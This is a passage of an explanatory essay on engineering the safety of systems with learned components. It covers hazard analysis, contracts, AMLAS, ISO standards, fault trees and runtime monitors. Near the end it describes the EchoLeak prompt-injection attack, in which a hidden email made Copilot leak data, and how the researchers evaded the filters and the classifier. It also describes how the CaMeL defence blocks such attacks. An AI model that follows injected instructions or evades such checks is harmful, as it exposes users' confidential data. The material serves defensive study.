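The term after the minus sign is the chance that the first run of five ends exactly at frame $n$, which requires five detections, a miss just before them and no earlier run. Repeating the calculation up to $n = 20$ gives $F_{20} \approx 7.1 \times 10^{-7}$, or about 7 failures in 10 million encounters. The number is so small because the car fails only if the detector misses at least four frames, spaced so that no five detections occur in a row. Three misses would leave 17 detections in at most four groups, so at least one group would contain five or more.

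Now suppose the detector finds 99% of pedestrians in every frame and the other 1% in none. Smith and colleagues describe a pedestrian in dark clothing against a dark background, whom a detector might miss despite good average performance. The detector still scores 99%, but the car now fails in 1 encounter in 100, about 14,000 times as often as before. Even a little clustering makes failures much more common. If the detector misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000 completely and its other misses are random, it can still score 99%, but the car will fail about once in 1,000 encounters.

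A defender of model-level evaluation could reply that the tester chose the wrong score, and that counting the pedestrians whom the detector misses in a whole sequence of frames would reveal the difference without a car. This is fair, but the tester has to know the controller's rule to choose the right count. If the engineers change the rule from five detections to three, or allow only ten frames, the tester may need a different measurement. The engineers also need to know whether the detector misses a pedestrian in some frames or in all of them, because a looser braking rule would not help pedestrians it never detects, while a second sensor such as radar might.

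The example is a problem for Leveson too. STPA would list "The detector misses a pedestrian for many frames in a row" as a worst-case scenario for both detectors, which gives no reason to prefer one. Leveson suggests in *Engineering a Safer World* that there may be better ways to understand risk than calculating probabilities, but choosing between these two detectors requires measuring how probable that scenario is for each.

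### What a model cannot know about its user

An attacker can also deliberately combine harmless parts into a harmful whole. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI safety is not a model property*, the 2024 essay that O'Keefe answered, is mainly about this kind of misuse. It uses the example of phishing, in which a criminal sends an email to trick someone into opening a malicious link or attachment. The email may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to click a link. The malicious content is on the linked page, which the criminal never has to show the model, so a developer could stop the model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all.

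Narayanan and Kapoor make the same argument about disinformation. Research on vaccine hesitancy found that, on social media, true but misleading information had about 50 times the effect of false information. Someone could therefore ask a truthful model for accurate news summaries and add the misleading context afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor would put most defences, such as email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses, where the attack arrives. They also expect a company that hosts a model to do better by reviewing an account's whole history, which may contain hundreds of requests, than by judging each request alone.

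They allow a few exceptions to the claim that safety can be judged only for the whole system. Sexual images of children are harmful however they are used, so a model can block them without information about the context. Another exception is copyrighted text that a model has memorised. They originally included sexual images made without the subject's consent, but withdrew this after a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine whether the person consented. Many developers block all nude images anyway. They can accept that restriction, but a model that refused to write any emails would be hard to justify.

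Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument applies less strongly to accidents and to hidden instructions that hijack a model. They still want people to attack models in tests, mainly for early warning of what criminals will soon be able to do. Their argument also depends on how much the model can see, which the harness partly determines. A coding assistant that has read an entire project has far more context than a chatbot with a single request. The extra context does little to stop an attacker, who can choose what to reveal and split a job across several sessions. It is much more useful for preventing honest mistakes in a company's own product, where the harness can supply facts such as whether a database is live.

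Narayanan and Kapoor think the common belief that safety belongs to the model persists because it would be convenient for everyone if it were true. Companies could be confident that a model was safe before releasing it, and researchers could work on safety with the technical methods they already have. Responsibility would also be clear, since a company would be liable if and only if its model broke a safety guarantee. This may explain the belief, but it does not show that the belief is false. A simpler explanation is that a model's developer often has nothing else to test.

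### Whether anyone can evaluate a whole system

If safety depends on the whole system and the conditions in which it is used, evaluating it may seem impossible. Ten parts with five relevant states each have almost 10 million combinations, not counting differences in users or in conditions such as the weather.

STPA avoids this count by starting from the hazards. Leveson and Thomas recommend listing no more than about seven to ten at first. Analysts can also draw a whole flight crew as one box and separate the pilots later if the details matter. The work in the third step grows with the number of commands. Twelve commands and four types of unsafe action give 48 questions, though some will have several answers. Leveson and Thomas suggest that the system should include whatever the designers have some control over. The engineers of a nuclear plant can control a release of radioactive material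 but not the wind that carries it, so the release is a hazard and the wind is part of the surroundings.

The analysis also produces requirements for individual parts. For example, it might limit how many people the pedestrian detector may miss for 20 frames in a row, which a tester can check without a car. People who take this view still test models, but they use the hazards to decide what to measure.

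It is harder to say how well the method works. Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison STPA found all the causes that older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. But Leveson developed the method, and both of them teach it. Sharma and colleagues, who had not used it before, found gaps in an existing vehicle's design. But when they wrote twelve detailed scenarios, the causes repeated after the first three, and they kept only the basic ones. They also thought that the first step, identifying accidents and hazards, still lacked a systematic procedure. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, offers a more formal version of the last step, partly because beginners get stuck there and partly to help reviewers find gaps. Kästner points out in *Safety* that no method can guarantee that analysts will find every hazard.

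General-purpose assistants are harder to analyse than brakes. A braking controller has one main command, which specifies how hard to brake. A coding assistant with shell access also has one main command, but that command can contain almost any program, so nobody can list all the circumstances in which it would be unsafe. Analysts can group programs by their effects, such as deleting data or sending it elsewhere, but a harmless-looking script may do either. Dobbe says it would be naive to expect these methods to transfer easily to AI, because AI systems are so flexible. He still thinks it is worth trying, because people who try to write down the constraints may discover that they should not use AI for the job.

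## The case for assuring parts against stated assumptions and then combining them

People who set constraints on a system usually have to assign each one to a particular part. For example, an STPA analysis might limit how many pedestrians a detector may miss. The developers then have to show that the detector stays within that limit, but their evidence holds only under certain conditions, because a detector that does well in daylight may do badly at night. Some engineers therefore write these conditions down, test the part under them, and check that the rest of the system maintains them. They agree with Leveson that safety is a property of the whole system, but think they can establish much of it one part at a time.

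### What goes into a contract

A *contract* consists of an assumption $A$ about a part's surroundings and a guarantee $G$ that the part provides whenever $A$ holds. If $A$ is false, the part may do anything. For the pedestrian detector in the braking system, $A$ might be that it is daylight, the lens is clean and the car is travelling below 50 kilometres per hour. $G$ might be that the detector reports each pedestrian in at least five consecutive frames of the first 20, and gives the distance from the front bumper. No trained model will do this every time, so the contract also needs a failure rate, such as one pedestrian in 10,000.

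The combination is sound only if the surroundings satisfy $A$ and the other parts can work with $G$. Something has to keep the lens clean and switch the function off at dusk. The braking controller's own contract must not assume more than the detector guarantees. A reviewer who compares the two contracts can spot the mismatch between camera and bumper distances before anyone builds a car. A guarantee of detection in 99% of frames would also fail this check, because it doesn't specify how the misses cluster.

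Contracts can also improve the tests of ordinary software. An engineer who replaces the detector with a stub no longer has to guess which outputs to write, because the stub should produce the worst outputs that $G$ allows, such as a pedestrian who appears in only five of the 20 frames. A pass is then evidence that the software works with any detector that meets the contract, including later versions. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) credits Burton and colleagues with bringing contracts to machine learning so that engineers could verify a system module by module.

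### How much of the risk lies in the assumption

Suppose that the hazard cannot arise as long as the assumption holds, the model delivers its guarantee and the software does its job, which we can call $S$. Every hazardous case then belongs to one of three groups: $A$ fails; $A$ holds but $G$ fails; or both hold and the software fails. The groups do not overlap, so

$$P(\text{hazard}) \le P(\text{not }A) + P(A,\ \text{not }G) + P(A,\ G,\ \text{not }S).$$

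The chance that $A$ holds and $G$ fails equals $P(A)$ times the chance that $G$ fails given $A$. It therefore cannot exceed the second of those numbers. The same reasoning applies to the last term, which gives

$$P(\text{hazard}) \le P(\text{not }A) + P(\text{not }G \mid A) + P(\text{not }S \mid A, G).$$

If the three probabilities for a journey are 0.001, 0.0001 and 0.000001, the bound is 0.001101, and about 91% of it comes from the chance that the assumption fails. Halving that chance would lower the bound by 45%, while making the model ten times more reliable would lower it by only 8%.

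The bound holds whether or not the failures are independent. Bad weather might impair the camera, the model and the brakes at once, but the sum would still be at least as high as the system's failure rate. However, engineers have to estimate each term under the right conditions. The last term is the software's failure rate when it receives outputs from a model that is meeting its guarantee.

The bound can be too pessimistic, because a dirty lens does no harm when the road is empty. It can also be too optimistic if $A$, $G$ and working software do not rule out the hazard. In Kästner's building with separate fire and flood controls, the flood-control company assumed that water on the floor comes from a leak. If nobody writes that assumption down, the building still burns even though every contract holds. A complete bound would need a fourth term for hazards that arise when every contract is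 met, which tests of the parts cannot estimate.

A probability for the assumption "the input contains no hostile instructions" describes past traffic, but an attacker who learns which inputs a model's guarantee doesn't cover can send such inputs every time.

### From a collision hazard to a stop-sign detector

Researchers at the University of York have developed a procedure of this kind called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out its six stages. Paterson and colleagues later applied all six to one component, a model that finds stop signs in a self-driving car's camera images. The example is an illustration, so the steps matter more than the exact figures.

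AMLAS starts from hazards that the vehicle's engineers have already identified, such as a car missing a stop sign and hitting another car. In the first stage, *scoping*, the engineers work out what the detector must do to avoid them. They decide how many missed signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful human driver, given how many signs the car will pass. The camera captures many frames of each sign, so the number of detections the car needs depends on the frame rate and the rule in its decision software. The car's top speed and worst-case braking determine how early it needs those detections.

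The detector must therefore meet three requirements, none of which refers to machine learning. It must find any stop sign on the car's path in 95% of the frames taken within 80 metres of the sign. False detections must occur in fewer than 1% of frames, since a needless stop could cause a rear-end collision. The detector must also place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position, because the car might otherwise obey a sign meant for another road.

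The second stage translates the original requirements into *machine-learning requirements*, which specify what the model must do to address the vehicle's hazards. Testers commonly grade object detectors by mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that combines missed objects, false alarms and how closely the predicted boxes overlap the true ones. Paterson and colleagues require a score of at least 0.90 across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, damage to the sign and objects in front of it. Experts then review, or engineers check in a simulation, whether a model that meets these requirements would also meet the original ones.

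The example's numbers show why that check matters. Suppose a detector finds the sign in exactly 90% of frames, draws perfect boxes and never raises a false alarm. Its average precision is 0.90, so it passes, but the car needs 95%. Paterson and colleagues do say that engineers must justify the threshold against all three original requirements. Hawkins and colleagues translate finding pedestrians "in their correct position" into a rule that no box may be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that fits the pedestrian. A model that drew no boxes would satisfy this rule, so the rule must be paired with a limit on misses.

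The third stage covers *data*. The images must be relevant, accurate, balanced across types of sign, and complete enough to include each realistic combination of conditions. Paterson and colleagues list levels for six conditions, which give 1,728 combinations, though some will be impossible. The images in the example come from Germany, so the developers remove those with signs that are not used on British roads. They also find too few images of heavy rain and add synthetic ones.

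In the fourth stage, *model learning*, the developers train many candidate models, record the reason for each design choice, and select the model with the best balance between missed signs and false alarms. In the fifth stage, *verification*, the testers use data that the developers have not seen and include difficult scenes, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. They also increase the fog until the model's score drops below 0.90, which sets a limit for the contract. The engineers can rely on the guarantee up to that density of fog, and must show that the car will not drive itself in anything thicker.

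Engineers test the *integration* in the sixth stage, deployment. The car's computer is the one the developers expected, but it needs a lighter version of the inference software, which stores the model's weights at lower precision. This could make the detector worse even though no one has retrained it. The engineers repeat the verification tests on the car's hardware and check the results against the three original requirements. They also keep a log of assumptions about the sensors, the software libraries and the likely inputs, and plan how to monitor these once the car is in use.

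AMLAS does not cover testing the whole car, and each AMLAS argument explicitly assumes that the vehicle's engineers gave the model the right requirements. That assumption can be wrong. When a hospital began using an AI system to diagnose prostate cancer, it emerged that the model could identify cancer correctly but mark too little of the affected tissue. The original hazard analysis had not included this hazard, so the developers went back to the analysis.

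Teams have also applied AMLAS to emergency braking for pedestrians, drug dose recommendations for sepsis, and wildfire alerts. These projects show that people can carry out the procedure, but a lower accident rate would be stronger evidence for it. Paterson and colleagues are still evaluating AMLAS, and they call the choice of precise metrics an open question. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) criticises AMLAS for concentrating on the period before deployment.

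### Parts for cars that nobody has designed yet

AMLAS requires a known vehicle, but a supplier may want to sell one part to many carmakers. ISO 26262 lets the supplier write down assumptions about the vehicle and develop the part to suit them. Such a part is called a *safety element out of context*, and McDermid and colleagues give an electric motor as an example. Renesas, a chip maker, develops most of its safety products this way and explains that a customer can use such a part if the assumptions prove valid during integration.

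The supplier's evidence therefore depends on the assumptions behind it. If a supplier tests a pedestrian detector with a camera 1.4 metres above the road, a lorry maker that wants to mount the camera at 2.5 metres would have to lower it or test the detector again. The standard lists the information that customers need but gives little guidance on recording the assumptions so that someone can check them systematically.

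ISO 26262 deals with faults, such as a broken circuit or a programming error. A detector can miss a pedestrian without having such a fault. ISO 21448 covers functions that can be dangerous even when they work as designed. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), usually known as ISO/PAS 8800, adds guidance for AI to both standards. It deals with unsafe vehicle behaviour caused by "output insufficiencies", meaning outputs that are not good enough for their purpose.

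*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains that the standards fit together by having engineers treat the AI system, which may contain several models, as one element of the vehicle and allocate safety requirements to it. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), the more detailed requirements should draw on those allocated requirements, a definition of the possible inputs, and any shortcomings that appear in operation. The definition of inputs plays much the same role as $A$, and the requirements play the role of $G$. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) notes that ISO/PAS 8800 also expects engineers to maintain the safety argument throughout the system's life.

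However, *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already divided the vehicle's acceptable risk into error rates for the AI component. That division does not yet exist for cars that drive themselves in some conditions and ask a person to take over in others. The guidance also does not go into particular methods, such as deep neural networks. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) tries to build a safety argument around the hazard of delayed steering in a vehicle that contains a language model, and finds the solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 incomplete.

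### Dividing a safety target among components

In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) describe a way to make the division, with the example of an underwater robot that inspects pipelines and power cables. They begin with the data that passes between parts and ask what would happen if it were late, wrong or missing. If the object detector misclassifies something, the robot could steer erratically, come too close to a pipeline or hit it.

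Dong and colleagues then link causes to consequences in a *fault tree*. The unwanted outcome, such as failing to keep a safe distance from the pipeline, goes at the top, and component failures go at the bottom. Any one of the failures below an OR gate is enough to cause the event above it, while an AND gate requires all of them. Engineers can enter probabilities at the bottom and calculate upwards, or start with an acceptable probability at the top and look for a practical set of component targets.

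Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose the operator will accept losing a safe distance in 1 mission out of 10,000. The engineers allow 0.00002 of this 0.0001 for failures of the thrusters, which leaves 0.00008 for misclassifications. A misclassification matters only if the backup, a guidance system that uses sound, fails too. If the backup fails in 1 case out of 50, the detector's target is

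$$\frac{0.00008}{0.02} = 0.004,$$

or 1 mission in 250. But the figure of 1 in 50 has to describe the backup's failures in missions where the detector has already failed. If clutter around a pipeline confuses both, the backup might fail in 1 of 5 such missions, and the detector's target would tighten to 1 in 2,500. The earlier bound adds probabilities and so needs no independence. An AND gate multiplies them, and engineers who wrongly assume independence there could set a target ten times too loose.

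The target for the whole system also needs a basis. Dong and colleagues suggest matching the record of the human divers and remote operators who do the work now, but say a lack of data on their performance could prevent this.

To compare the detector with its target, they estimate the chance that it misclassifies a random input:

$$\lambda = \int \mathbf{1}[x \text{ is misclassified}]\; Op(x)\, dx.$$

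The *operational profile*, $Op(x)$, describes how likely each input $x$ is in actual use. On one artificial dataset, the model's average error rate was about 0.30% when every region of the input space counted equally, but 0.49% when the researchers weighted the regions by the operational profile, because the model tended to make mistakes where inputs were most common. The estimate applies only to the use it was made for, so a customer with different inputs would need a new one. The method also treats successive inputs as independent, which consecutive camera frames are not.

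### Image captions and tax returns

All these methods require someone to state what a learned part guarantees. In *Feature Interactions on Steroids*, Kästner, Kang and Apel (2021) argue that learned parts lack the kind of specification ordinary software can have, so engineers cannot deduce a combination's behavior from what they know about its parts.

Their main example is an image-captioning program from a 2017 study by Nushi and colleagues. The program has three trained parts. A detector looks for objects from a vocabulary of 1,000 and gives each a confidence score. A language model then writes 500 plausible sentences using the detected words, without access to the image. Finally, a ranker compares the sentences with the image and picks one.

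For one photograph, the program produced the caption "A blender sitting on top of a cake", although there was no blender. The detector had reported one, but with low confidence. The language model had used that wrong word in a strange sentence, but had ranked the sentence only 108th out of 500. The ranker had chosen a sentence containing a doubtful object, but none of its top candidates was much better. Every part had done something slightly wrong, and nobody could say which one caused the error.

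Another photograph showed a teddy bear, a pair of glasses and a keyboard. The program's caption put the bear on top of a computer, which was not in the picture. The researchers corrected the detector's output, removing "computer" and raising its confidence in the real objects to 100%. The caption got worse, describing a person wearing glasses and holding the bear, although the picture contained no person. Kästner and colleagues suspect that the glasses now had more influence on the caption, and that the language model scored them as more plausible on a person than on a teddy bear.

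This result is awkward for contracts, because a better detector still meets the old guarantee and so should do no harm when it replaces the old one. The difficulty is that trained parts can adapt to each other. A ranker trained on a faulty detector's outputs may have learned to discount its usual mistakes, and would then depend on the unwritten assumption that those mistakes will continue. It is unclear whether that happened with the teddy bear.

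Kästner and colleagues contrast the captions with a program for tax returns. One part calculates a person's income, another calculates the deductions, and a third writes the return. Each part's output is either right or wrong for the inputs it received. If the deductions are wrong only because the income figure was wrong, the fault lies in the income part. Fixing that part should never make the program less correct overall, though it may reveal a bug in another part that the first bug had hidden.

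Real software is rarely specified as clearly as the tax program. Kästner and colleagues acknowledge that most specifications are informal and incomplete, and that developers often write none. But programmers can usually supply one when they need to settle a dispute. Captions are also an unusually hard case for contracts, because people judge them partly by taste, whereas whether a stop sign stands 40 metres ahead is a matter of fact. A requirement that a detector find the sign in 95% of frames is only a partial specification, because it leaves open which frames the detector may miss, but a tester can still check whether a detector meets it.

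### Dividing systems into parts anyway

Ordinary software can have the same problem. Kästner and colleagues describe two plugins for the blogging program WordPress. One replaces the marker "[:weather:]" with a forecast, and the other replaces ":]" with a smiling face. Each works alone, but if the second runs first, it destroys the end of the weather marker. Better contracts would be hard to write. Requiring that each plugin receive the author's original text would rule out using both, while allowing for any change by other plugins would make it possible to guarantee almost nothing about the result.

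Devices also interact through their physical surroundings. Kästner and colleagues quote the software researcher Michael Jackson as saying that "the physical world has no compositionality". In a house with automatic heating, fans and windows, a fan may blow warm air from the heater out of an open window. To specify exactly how the heater affects the temperature, its designers would need to know the layout of the house and what the other devices were doing.

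They nevertheless advise engineers to keep dividing systems into parts, because people cannot understand a large system all at once and imperfect divisions work most of the time. Most WordPress plugins, for example, run together without trouble. But engineers need to expect interactions and prepare for them. A plugin can come with a test that must pass whatever else the user installs, so the weather plugin's test would fail as soon as someone added the plugin that inserts smiling faces. Engineers can also check the parts in pairs for conflicts, such as one between a heater and a smart switch that controls its power.

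Designers can settle some conflicts before they know what will cause them. If a car's cruise control, emergency braking and map each suggest a different speed, the car can take the lowest. This rule works because its designers know about driving, and they would need a different one for a house or a phone. Designers can also isolate parts to prevent some interactions altogether.

Engineers can often choose whether to divide a task among several trained models or train one model to do all of it. Some entrants in the captioning competition trained a single model for the whole task, and some researchers have trained one network to steer a car directly from its sensor data. A single model avoids mismatches between trained parts, but it gives engineers fewer places to test when something goes wrong.

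### Assumptions that nobody can test in advance

More recent work on assurance cases tries to make the assumptions explicit and keep them up to date. The National Academies describe an approach that begins with a catalogue of scenarios, such as turning right across a pedestrian crossing. Designers then set data and accuracy requirements for each scenario, with stricter limits where a mistake would do more harm. Good results in a common scenario then can't offset poor results in a rare one.

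The National Academies also want each learned component to have a detector for unfamiliar inputs, and the whole system to have one for conditions outside those it was designed for. Runtime checks like these would reduce the largest term in the earlier bound. If they detected 90% of the cases in which $A$ fails, and the car then always stopped safely, that term would fall from 0.001 to 0.0001 and the whole bound from 0.001101 to 0.000201.

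Such detectors are often trained models too, and they make mistakes. Developers can test them only on unfamiliar inputs they have collected or imagined. The National Academies conclude that nobody can check before deployment whether these inputs represent the surprises the system will meet. So the assumption, which may account for most of the risk, may also have the weakest evidence behind it.

Evidence for the guarantee is also limited. Researchers can prove some properties of small networks mathematically, but in 2025 the National Academies judged that the networks these methods can handle are orders of magnitude smaller than the models used for perception. Developers of larger models have to rely mainly on tests. Methods for evaluating a complete application with learned parts were "largely a green field".

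General-purpose models are even harder to describe in a contract. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 112 studies and gives several reasons why engineers can no longer simply break a safety claim down according to a specification. Developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. Prompts, tools and retrieved documents affect its behaviour, and an outside supplier may update it after the customer has finished the safety case.

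Lee and colleagues respond with reusable templates for claims, arguments and evidence. They want each claim to state its context, the limits of the developer's control, and what the developer assumes the model can do. For the coding assistant, the team might narrow the claim "it will not change a live database without a person's consent" to one version of the model, with a fixed list of tools, in a harness that labels live databases correctly. If the supplier updates the model, the team has to reassess the claim.

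When there is no correct answer to test against, developers may instead claim that a system is no worse than the person or program it replaces. This claim doesn't require a full specification, but it depends on the quality of the comparison. Lee and colleagues point out that the older system may never have had formal certification.

They describe a wider move from reasoning about components to reasoning about models, tools and governance together. Contracts can still be useful in that setting, but their conditions become harder to maintain as the number of conditions grows. A coding assistant that installs new tools during a task changes its own environment, so a check its developers made before release may no longer apply.

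## The case for software that keeps an unreliable model within safe limits

If an assistant can change its own environment, its developers cannot list every condition under which its model must behave well. Some engineers therefore rely on the model for as little as possible. They expect it to make mistakes and use simpler software, which people can inspect, to stop those mistakes from causing harm.

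Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, call this the dependability perspective. They put the trustworthiness perspective at the other end of the spectrum, where assurance of the model itself comes from careful training, testing and built-in restrictions. In *Planning for Mistakes*, another chapter of his textbook, Kästner similarly advises designers to treat a model as an unreliable component and to assume that any single prediction may be wrong. He also warns against relying on an average error rate, because mistakes can cluster, as they did for one of the two pedestrian detectors with the same score.

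Bloomfield and Rushby also doubt that testing alone could justify enough confidence in a model. If engineers know only that a system has run for $n$ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another $n$ without failing is about one half. Airliners need a critical failure rate of about one per billion hours, and demonstrating that by testing alone would take roughly 115,000 years. Aircraft engineers need far less testing because they understand their designs. If they are already 95% confident that a design contains no faults, $n$ hours without a failure make another $10n$ likely. Nobody understands a large neural network well enough to start with that confidence, but engineers can have it for a small piece of conventional software.

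### Narrow channels and fixed rules

*Isolation* stops a fault in one part from spreading to others. Designers put each part in its own compartment, decide which messages it needs to exchange, and have trusted software carry those messages and block the rest. Kästner and colleagues cite Android phones, where an app cannot read another app's files or screen. Apps communicate through the operating system, which can stop one from making a phone call without permission. Isolation also leaves fewer interactions to check. Ten parts that can all affect one another form 45 pairs, but if each communicates only with a central program, there are ten channels to inspect.

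A US Navy ship lacked such barriers. A data entry led to a division by zero in a database application, the error spread to a central control component, and the crew needed three hours to reboot the ship.

Kästner doubts that isolation helps much with models that only make predictions, because a wrong prediction passes through the permitted channel as ordinary data. A pedestrian detector with no access to the brakes' software can still wrongly report that the road is empty. Isolation is more useful for a coding assistant, whose outputs can be commands. If the harness runs those commands on a copy of the project that doesn't contain the password for the live database, a mistaken command cannot reach the customers' data.

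Some parts of a system have to affect the same thing, so designers need a rule for settling conflicts. For example, a car can take the lowest speed proposed by any of its functions. Each function's limit then holds whatever other functions the manufacturer adds later. A new function with a bad model can slow the car unnecessarily but cannot make it go faster than the others allow.

This rule protects the car only when slowing down is the safer choice. If the car needs to speed up to clear a level crossing, any function that proposes a lower speed will prevent it, and a false alarm could stop the car in a fast lane. A coding assistant's harness can use a similar rule, where any check can block a command and no other check can overrule it. This is useful for stopping destructive commands, but it could also block an urgent repair.

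### A monitor with a simple backup

A *runtime monitor* checks a system while it operates and intervenes when the system is about to break a safety rule. Bloomfield and Rushby's clearest example is a drone that may fly only inside a fixed area, or geofence. A model can fly the drone in any way within that area. A conventional navigation system measures the drone's position independently of the model, and the monitor calculates how much room the drone has to stop before the boundary. When there is barely enough, the monitor hands control to a conventional guidance system, which keeps the drone inside.

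Suppose the drone flies straight towards the boundary at speed $v$. The backup takes time $t$ to respond and then slows the drone at a rate $a$, and the navigation system may be wrong by a distance $e$. The monitor must intervene at a distance of at least

$$d = e + vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

At 20 metres per second, with a delay of half a second, braking of 4 metres per second squared and a navigation error of up to 5 metres, $d$ is 65 metres. If those figures are right, the drone stays inside however badly the model flies it. If a tailwind reduces the braking to 3 metres per second squared, the drone needs almost 82 metres and could overshoot by 17 metres. The engineers no longer need a guarantee about the model's behaviour, but they still rely on assumptions about the wind, the navigation system and the backup.

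The backup does not have to shut everything down. In one of Kästner's examples, a driverless train loses its laser sensor and continues with cameras, but more slowly and at a greater distance from obstacles. Designers also have to choose what happens when the safety software itself fails. If the program that reads a train door's pressure sensor crashes, the door should stay open.

For language-model agents, the harness can do the monitoring. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, propose that the harness collect evidence before any consequential action, for example about whether the user authorised the action and whether the target is the right one. The harness can then allow the action, add restrictions, request a new plan, ask a person or fall back to something safer.

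### Reading email and sending data out

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their organisation's emails and files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found a flaw in it, later named EchoLeak, and reported it privately to Microsoft. An outsider could send an employee an email with hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, it could retrieve the email, follow the instructions and leak confidential data to an outside server, without the employee clicking on anything. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that Microsoft fixed the flaw in May, before its public disclosure in June, and that there was no evidence that criminals had used it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave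 it 7.5.

Each ability involved was acceptable alone. An assistant that summarises email has to read messages from strangers, and one that answers questions about a company has to read its files. Loading outside content to display an answer is also normal. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against giving an agent private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world all at once.

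The researchers got past all of Copilot's existing defences, which included filters restricting links and outside connections, and a classifier trained to detect malicious instructions. Such a classifier is another unreliable model, and an attacker can keep rewording a message until it passes. A rule limiting where confidential data may go does not depend on recognising the attack.

### How CaMeL separates instructions from data

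In *prompt injection*, an agent follows instructions hidden in text it was only supposed to read. CaMeL, a harness that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, is meant to prevent this through its design. It builds on Willison's idea of dividing the work between two models. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes CaMeL's main parts.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to email a summary of Monday's meeting notes to a colleague, Dana. A *planner* model receives this request and descriptions of the available tools, but never the notes. It uses a restricted form of Python to write a short program that fetches the notes, summarises them and sends the summary to Dana. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and stores the notes where the planner cannot see them. To get the summary, the interpreter passes the notes to a *quarantined* model, which has no tools and can only return an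 answer. If someone has hidden an instruction in the notes that says to email them to a stranger, the quarantined model might write an odd summary, but the program contains no step that emails a stranger.

An attacker could still tamper with the data that a planned step uses. If the user had asked the assistant to send the summary to whoever is organising the next meeting, the address would come from the notes, and an attacker could have changed it. The interpreter therefore tags each value with its source and who may read it, and copies these tags to anything it calculates from that value. Before each tool call, it runs a policy, a small function that checks the tool, its inputs and their tags, then allows or refuses the call. For example, a policy could refuse to send private notes to anyone not allowed to read them.

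### What the protection costs

Researchers often test such defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday tasks with attacks hidden in the data. According to the summary in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stops nearly all of these attacks while completing a comparable share of tasks.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found a much larger drop in task completion when they reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks. With its policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack in the runs that finished. But it completed only 18 of 48 task attempts (37.5%) with each of two models, about half as many as with the policies off.

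They also worked out which part of the design provided the protection. In 97 of the 144 combinations of a task and an attack, the attack needed a tool or file that the program for that task would never use, and separating the two models was generally enough to defeat it. In the other 47, the program might already contain the steps the attacker needed, so the policies mattered. In one exception among the 97, the task told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. The planner wrote a program that could carry out whatever the file said, which let attackers back in when the policies were off. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) explains that a two-model design has no solution for tasks whose steps appear only in untrusted data, because the planner would have to read that data to plan them.

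The loss in task completion will probably shrink somewhat as models improve. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, ran CaMeL without any policies in every agent of a benchmark where one agent delegates professional tasks to four others. Completion fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Planning a whole task before seeing any of the data is hard, and stronger models seem to be better at it.

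Even a better planner cannot complete a task that a policy forbids. Garby and colleagues deal with this by letting the program *endorse* an untrusted value, which means explicitly marking it as acceptable. Their agent completed about twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL with policies, and resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks. In both successful attacks, the user had asked the agent to make the payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. A tag showing that the request came from the file could not establish whether the request was genuine.

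### When the monitor and the model fail together

A monitor is needed only when the model is wrong, so its failure rate in those cases matters more than its overall rate, as with the underwater robot's backup. If the model and the monitor each fail once in 10,000 uses and their failures are independent, harm occurs once in 100 million uses. That rises to once in 100,000 if the monitor fails in a tenth of the cases where the model is wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby say that testing can't feasibly confirm independence and that there is little reason to expect it, because some scenes are hard for any detector to interpret. Kästner adds that models trained on the same data tend to make similar mistakes, and that even programs written separately often fail on the same inputs.

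A long record of successful interventions may be a poor guide to the failures still to come. Bloomfield and Rushby take an example from the safety researcher Philip Koopman in which two systems each have one serious failure per million uses. One has 100 faults, each appearing once in 100 million uses. The other has 100,000 faults, each appearing once in 100 billion uses. After a billion uses, engineers will have seen all the faults in the first system but only about 1% of those in the second. Even if they fixed every fault they had seen, the second system would be barely safer.

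Shared failure is a particular problem in driving. A geofence monitor needs only the drone's position, but a monitor for a car has to detect pedestrians, which usually takes a trained model. If it relies on the main system's perception, both will miss the same pedestrians. Bloomfield and Rushby say they are "torn" between two kinds of guard. Engineers may be able to assure a guard that uses no machine learning, but it can do little more than brake abruptly. A guard with trained perception could react earlier and more smoothly, but they see no way to assure it to the level required.

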